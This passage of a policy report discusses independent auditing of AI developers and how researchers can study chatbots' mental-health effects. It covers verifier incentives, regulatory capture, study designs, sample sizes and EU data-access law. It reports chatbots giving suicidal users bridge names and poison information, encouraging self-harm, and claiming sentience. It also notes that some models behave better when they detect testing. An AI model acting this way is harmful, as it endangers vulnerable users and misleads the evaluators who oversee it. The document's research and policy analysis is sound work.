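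The danger is that verifiers will compete to offer the easiest standard. Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, says companies opt in, and Kalkar and colleagues note that verification can help a company's defence in a civil case. The department will have to reject lenient standards when it reviews applicants, and it must run the pilot within its existing budget. The section of the act covering the pilot takes effect in October 2027, and the pilot ends in March 2031.

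Congress is considering compulsory assessments every six months by federally licensed IVOs. But according to DLA Piper, developers would still hire the IVO themselves under one bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Licensing can exclude incompetent verifiers, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed one.

### Cost, capture and immature methods

The largest developers could easily afford to pay into a compulsory fund. In the invented example, the cost was a tenth of one per cent of revenue. A small company might struggle with the same fixed charge for each evaluation, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale. Delay could be a bigger problem. They cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's model releases, and bids, objections and arbitration could easily take longer. The fund could save time by approving a group of evaluators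 in advance and assigning them in rotation.

The fund would also need enough evaluators. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. If three developers each released six models a year and each release needed that much work, the fund would need about eleven full-time specialists. A thorough audit would take many more, and some would have to withdraw because they used to work for a developer or own its shares. Malackowski and Malackowski argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the state's law describes a profession that doesn't exist. But The X Radio quoted Daniel Didech, who sponsored the law in the Illinois House, as saying that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms can do the work.

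Both could be right, because an accounting firm can check whether a developer followed its own procedures but not whether those procedures make a model safe. Illinois mostly requires the first kind of audit, which is easier. Requiring it now might attract people to the field by creating steady work, but it could also fill the field with firms that mainly know how to check paperwork.

Developers might also capture the licensing body, so that it serves them instead of the public. They have most of the expertise it needs, and California's law requires the agency to include engineers from competing AI companies in the groups that advise it on standards. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, according to Malackowski and Malackowski. That may show good faith, but companies rarely support rules they expect to hurt them. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure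 for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites Steven Callander's argument that while policymakers take time to learn about a new industry, the industry uses that time to gain political power.

A captured licensing body would do more damage if it also controlled the fund, since it could then direct every evaluation to its favourites. Kalkar and colleagues partly address this by proposing separate governance for the fund, but they would still house it inside the oversight body. Complete separation would be safer, though it would not protect either body from a hostile government. Wallsten notes that the US AI Safety Institute was "dismantled and repurposed" in less than two years.

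Antitrust law is mainly a problem for voluntary funds. Competitors that agree on how much to spend on safety testing and which assessors to accept could be accused of colluding to keep costs down or exclude a rival. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help. A fee set by law should reduce the risk further, because developers would not have to agree on anything with each other.

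The hardest objection to answer is that the methods are immature. Kalkar and colleagues accept that nobody has yet established shared standards for testing AI evaluators or proving that their methods work. An accountant can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier has no similar record to check. Even an honest, independent evaluator will report the wrong answer if the test is bad.

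Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as methods improve, have evaluators say when no reliable method exists for a question, and reserve part of the fund for developing better methods. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract would find it harder to admit that its test cannot answer a question, because the developer could hire a competitor that claimed its test could.

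## What researchers need from chatbot companies, and what they can get now

Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot gives bad advice. Finding out whether it harms its users is much harder, because the developer holds most of the conversations, and even the developer usually doesn't know what happened to the users afterwards.

| Question | Data needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| How does the chatbot answer test prompts? | Replies to prompts that researchers write, collected again for each new version | Anyone with an account |
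| How do real users talk with it? | Full conversations, with each user's sessions linked together | The developer, and each user for their own conversations |
| Does using it change people's health or behaviour? | Records of use, health measurements over time and a comparison group | Nobody has all of it |

A good result on one of these questions may not predict the results on the others. For example, a chatbot could pass every test on suicide and still keep a lonely user talking until four in the morning.

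The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, wants researchers to be able to follow anonymous users across many sessions. It points to Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide. According to the court filings, he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and was confiding in it within months. No single session would have revealed that change, and outsiders learned of it only because his family found the conversations and sued. (The Center advised the family's lawyers.)

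### Ordinary accounts

The cheapest method is to send a chatbot test prompts, by hand through an ordinary account or automatically through an API. In 2025 Jared Moore of Stanford and colleagues used invented mental-health scenarios to test whether chatbots could replace therapists. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the chatbots did significantly worse than human therapists given the same scenarios, and responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts only 80% of the time. When a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, OpenAI's GPT-4o expressed sympathy and then named three bridges.

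The researchers controlled all the data, and no real user's privacy was at risk. Outsiders can also compare rival products this way. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes a RAND study of three chatbots. ChatGPT declined to say which online resources were best for someone with suicidal thoughts, but both it and Claude tended to answer questions about which poisons were deadliest.

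But from invented prompts, researchers learn only how a chatbot treats the users they imagine. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots often handle a single, explicit cry for help well and do worse when signs that a user needs help emerge over a long conversation. Researchers can have another AI model play the user for hundreds of messages, but they would need real conversations to check whether that model behaves like a person. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Tests through the API can miss features of the app, such as its memory of earlier conversations.

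Prompt tests are still useful, because a chatbot that fails an easy one has a real problem. After his study, Moore decided that simulations weren't enough and began collecting real conversations.

### Conversations that users donate

Many chatbots let users export their conversations and give them to researchers without the developer's permission. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that their chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some of the 19 responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots.

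The researchers drew up 28 categories of message, such as those in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claims to have feelings. They had a Google model label every message and compared a sample of 560 labels with their own. The model's labels matched the human majority's 78% of the time.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long. Flirtation may keep people talking, or the most absorbed users may be the most likely to flirt.

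These percentages don't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users. The 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded conversations that showed no sign of delusion. The study had no comparison group and no diagnoses. It is good evidence of what can happen in such conversations, including a chatbot's failure to respond safely to a suicidal user, but it can't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused the delusions.

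Larger collections have similar problems. The Human Line Project has gathered almost 450 stories, but they all come from people who sought it out. WildChat, a public collection of donated conversations, has a broader mix of users, but many of its conversations are with obsolete models. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, argues that general collections like WildChat miss the long conversations of vulnerable people.

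Donation also carries privacy risks, including for the spouses and bosses whom people discuss with chatbots and who have not agreed to the donation. Masiello (2025), whose firm works for AI companies, argues in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* that chatbot conversations are easier to share than social media data because they involve only one user. This is only partly right, given what users disclose about other people. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details and will not release the full conversations, which protects the donors but stops other researchers from checking most of the labels.

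OpenAI supported the study with a gift and free API use, and Google also provided free API use. OpenAI had no control over the data, and the results were embarrassing for the company because 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

### Summaries made by the developer

A developer can analyse far more conversations than users could donate to researchers. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The classifiers detected 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations.

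The researchers compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users rarely or never showed most of the signs, but a small number showed some of them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this group.

OpenAI controlled the conversations and employed the lead authors. It published the instructions for its classifiers, so outsiders can try them on other conversations, but they cannot check the results on these. The method also detects only what researchers thought to look for. If ChatGPT had been encouraging users to stop taking their medication, 25 classifiers for emotional language would probably have missed it.

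Automated labels are least reliable for rare problems. When Moore and colleagues read all 133 messages that their model had flagged as violent thoughts about others, they agreed with the label on only 82. Such errors matter for the best-known figure on chatbots and mental illness, which OpenAI released with *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania".

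Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users actually show such signs, and a classifier catches all 7 but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 17 users, 10 of them by mistake. OpenAI called its figures rough estimates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, but outsiders can't tell how large the error might be.

Developers could let outsiders choose the questions without handing over any conversations. The Center for Humane Technology cites Sentinel, a US drug-safety system in which hospitals and insurers keep their own records. Researchers send queries and receive only the answers. With a similar system for chatbots, researchers could send the same query to every developer. Someone independent would still have to check that each developer had run it on complete records.

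### A secure facility

Researchers could learn more by reading full conversations in a secure facility, where they can analyse records but not take them away. Krewski's team reanalysed the air-pollution studies under similar conditions and found programming errors that they would have missed in summaries. No published study of chatbots appears to have used developers' logs in this way. The nearest equivalent is Meta's Instagram pilot, which does not include the content of posts and messages.

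The content of chatbot conversations is the most important data for researchers and also the most private. Removing names is not enough, because someone who mentions a small town, an unusual job and a recent divorce may be easy to recognise. A facility would need to vet researchers and check every table before releasing it. It should also ask users for consent, which would let it link their conversations to health records but would exclude anyone who refused. UK Biobank, which follows half a million volunteers and is open to approved researchers from anywhere, shows that people will agree to something similar for medicine.

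A secure facility would not stop a developer from supplying incomplete records, as Facebook did when it left out about half of its American users. The facility's staff would therefore need to draw the sample themselves or at least audit how the developer drew it.

In March 2026 the Partnership on AI held a workshop on suicide prevention at OpenAI's New York offices, attended by AI developers, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants repeatedly said they wanted a trusted third party to store sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. Nobody seems to have set one up.

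### Experiments run with the developer

Researchers cannot tell from conversations alone whether a chatbot changes people's lives, so OpenAI and MIT also ran a randomised trial. They recruited 2,539 adults, of whom 981 finished. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, in return for $100. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. OpenAI supplied specially configured accounts, and participants agreed to let the researchers analyse their conversations.

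*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. Among people who spent the same time chatting, either voice left users slightly less lonely than text did, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. This advantage faded with heavier use. Participants who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

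That last result attracts the most concern, but the trial cannot establish that heavy use caused it, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic while participants decided how long to talk. Those who socialised less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more, so socialising less may have led to some of the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, and Fang and colleagues accept that the holidays or the season might explain both changes.

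The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance and reported results that were awkward for OpenAI, but their design was a gentle test of ChatGPT. Participants used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Some people in Stanford's study had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. A month of short daily chats could easily miss the kind of harm they described.

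Researchers can't ethically assign people to spend hours a day with a chatbot to see whether they become ill, but they could ask randomly chosen heavy users to cut down. A developer could also test whether reminders to take a break work, as Masiello suggests. Phang and colleagues think users should have to opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. They are right, though opt-in experiments are smaller and less representative than the ones developers routinely run on their products.

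### Why rare harms need so many users

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new version of ChatGPT makes signs of psychosis or mania more common. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, about 7 people in a group of 10,000 users would show such signs in a given week. If the new version raised the rate by half, to 0.105%, 10 or 11 people in a second group of 10,000 would show them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

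The usual formula for the number of users needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.0007 and 0.00105, n comes to about 112,000. The researchers would then expect about 78 cases in one group and 118 in the other.

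Studying more common problems takes far fewer people. The second row of the table uses OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The last two rows are invented.

| Weekly rate before the change | Users needed per group to detect a rise of half |
|---|---|
| 0.07% (signs of psychosis or mania) | 112,000 |
| 0.15% (signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm) | 52,000 |
| 2% (a group at high risk) | 3,800 |
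| 10% (a common problem, such as poor sleep) | 680 |

At the $300 per participant assumed earlier, two groups of 112,000 people would cost about $67 million. OpenAI's largest mental-health grant would pay for about 330 people. If they were typical users, there would be a 79% chance that none of them showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. For a group the size of the OpenAI and MIT trial, which 981 people finished, that chance would be about 50%. Finding no psychosis in a study of this size would be almost no evidence about whether chatbots cause it, but a company could still cite the result to reassure people.

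OpenAI has no such problem, because it had about 800 million weekly users when it published its estimate. That estimate implies that about 560,000 people show these signs each week. Two groups of 112,000 would together be 0.03% of its users. OpenAI could compare them at little cost, although it would be counting signs in conversations rather than diagnoses.

Researchers with small budgets can do better by starting with people who are already ill. They could recruit people a hospital has just treated for a first episode of psychosis, find similar people without psychosis, and compare the two groups' earlier chatbot use. If a fifth of the healthy group had used chatbots heavily, and heavy use raised the risk by half, about 530 people in each group would be enough. At $300 per person, the study would cost roughly $320,000, about half the National Institute of Mental Health's median grant. Participants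 could donate their conversations, so the researchers would not have to rely on participants' memories.

This design has its own weakness, because someone who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot when friends have stopped answering. Dated conversations would help to establish whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. Small grants could pay for pilots of such studies, but not for a trial large enough to show that a chatbot is safe.

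### Europe's right to data

European researchers may soon be able to demand some of these records. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services, puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so as of December 2026 researchers cannot yet use the law to demand its data.

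Article 40 of the Act lets researchers collect publicly accessible data from a service. This is useful for studying Reddit but much less so for chatbots, because their conversations are mostly private. Vetted researchers can also request internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being.

A researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator, which Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) calls a Digital Services Coordinator. The regulator assesses the application and acts as the intermediary with the company. According to HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, applicants must disclose who funds the project and commit to publishing the results. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that they must also be independent of commercial interests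 but don't have to live in the EU. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it doesn't choose the researchers, which is a big improvement on every partnership Meta has offered.

The system has started slowly. Regulators began assessing applications on 29 October 2025, and by the following May only 49 researchers had used it, according to MLex's *Researchers' data access discussed with big tech at European Commission meeting* (2026). That month officials were still meeting companies to help launch the first requests. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how a regulator rejected their application. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, did get access for its investigation into whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

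The larger uncertainty is which ChatGPT conversations the law covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the question is still open. They point out that OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search function, and that the chat function may be one of them.

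A narrow reading of the law would keep researchers from seeing conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. ChatGPT will probably search when a girl asks for last night's football scores, but it may not when she writes that nobody would miss her.

### Protection for outside testers

Researchers who test chatbots without permission have weaker rights. Developers' terms of use restrict automated testing and attempts to get round safeguards, and a tester who poses as a 13-year-old probably breaks them too. The developer can close the tester's account. Masiello notes that Meta cut off social media researchers' access to its products to stop them from collecting data independently.

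In the United States, researchers' risk of prosecution has fallen. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people who are allowed to use a computer system do not break the main federal hacking law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge researchers who look for security flaws in good faith. But that policy may not cover research on chatbots' bad advice about self-harm, which is not obviously a security flaw, and neither change stops a developer from closing researchers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt research on AI models' trustworthiness from a ban on bypassing digital locks.

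That year Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to ban or sue good-faith testers who follow agreed rules. Such a promise would demand little of developers, but they could withdraw it, and each would decide what counted as good faith. A law could avoid both problems. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief by members of the team that studied the 19 users, recommends that governments make developers give outside auditors access to their models. Illinois will require this from 2028, but only for auditors the developer has hired.
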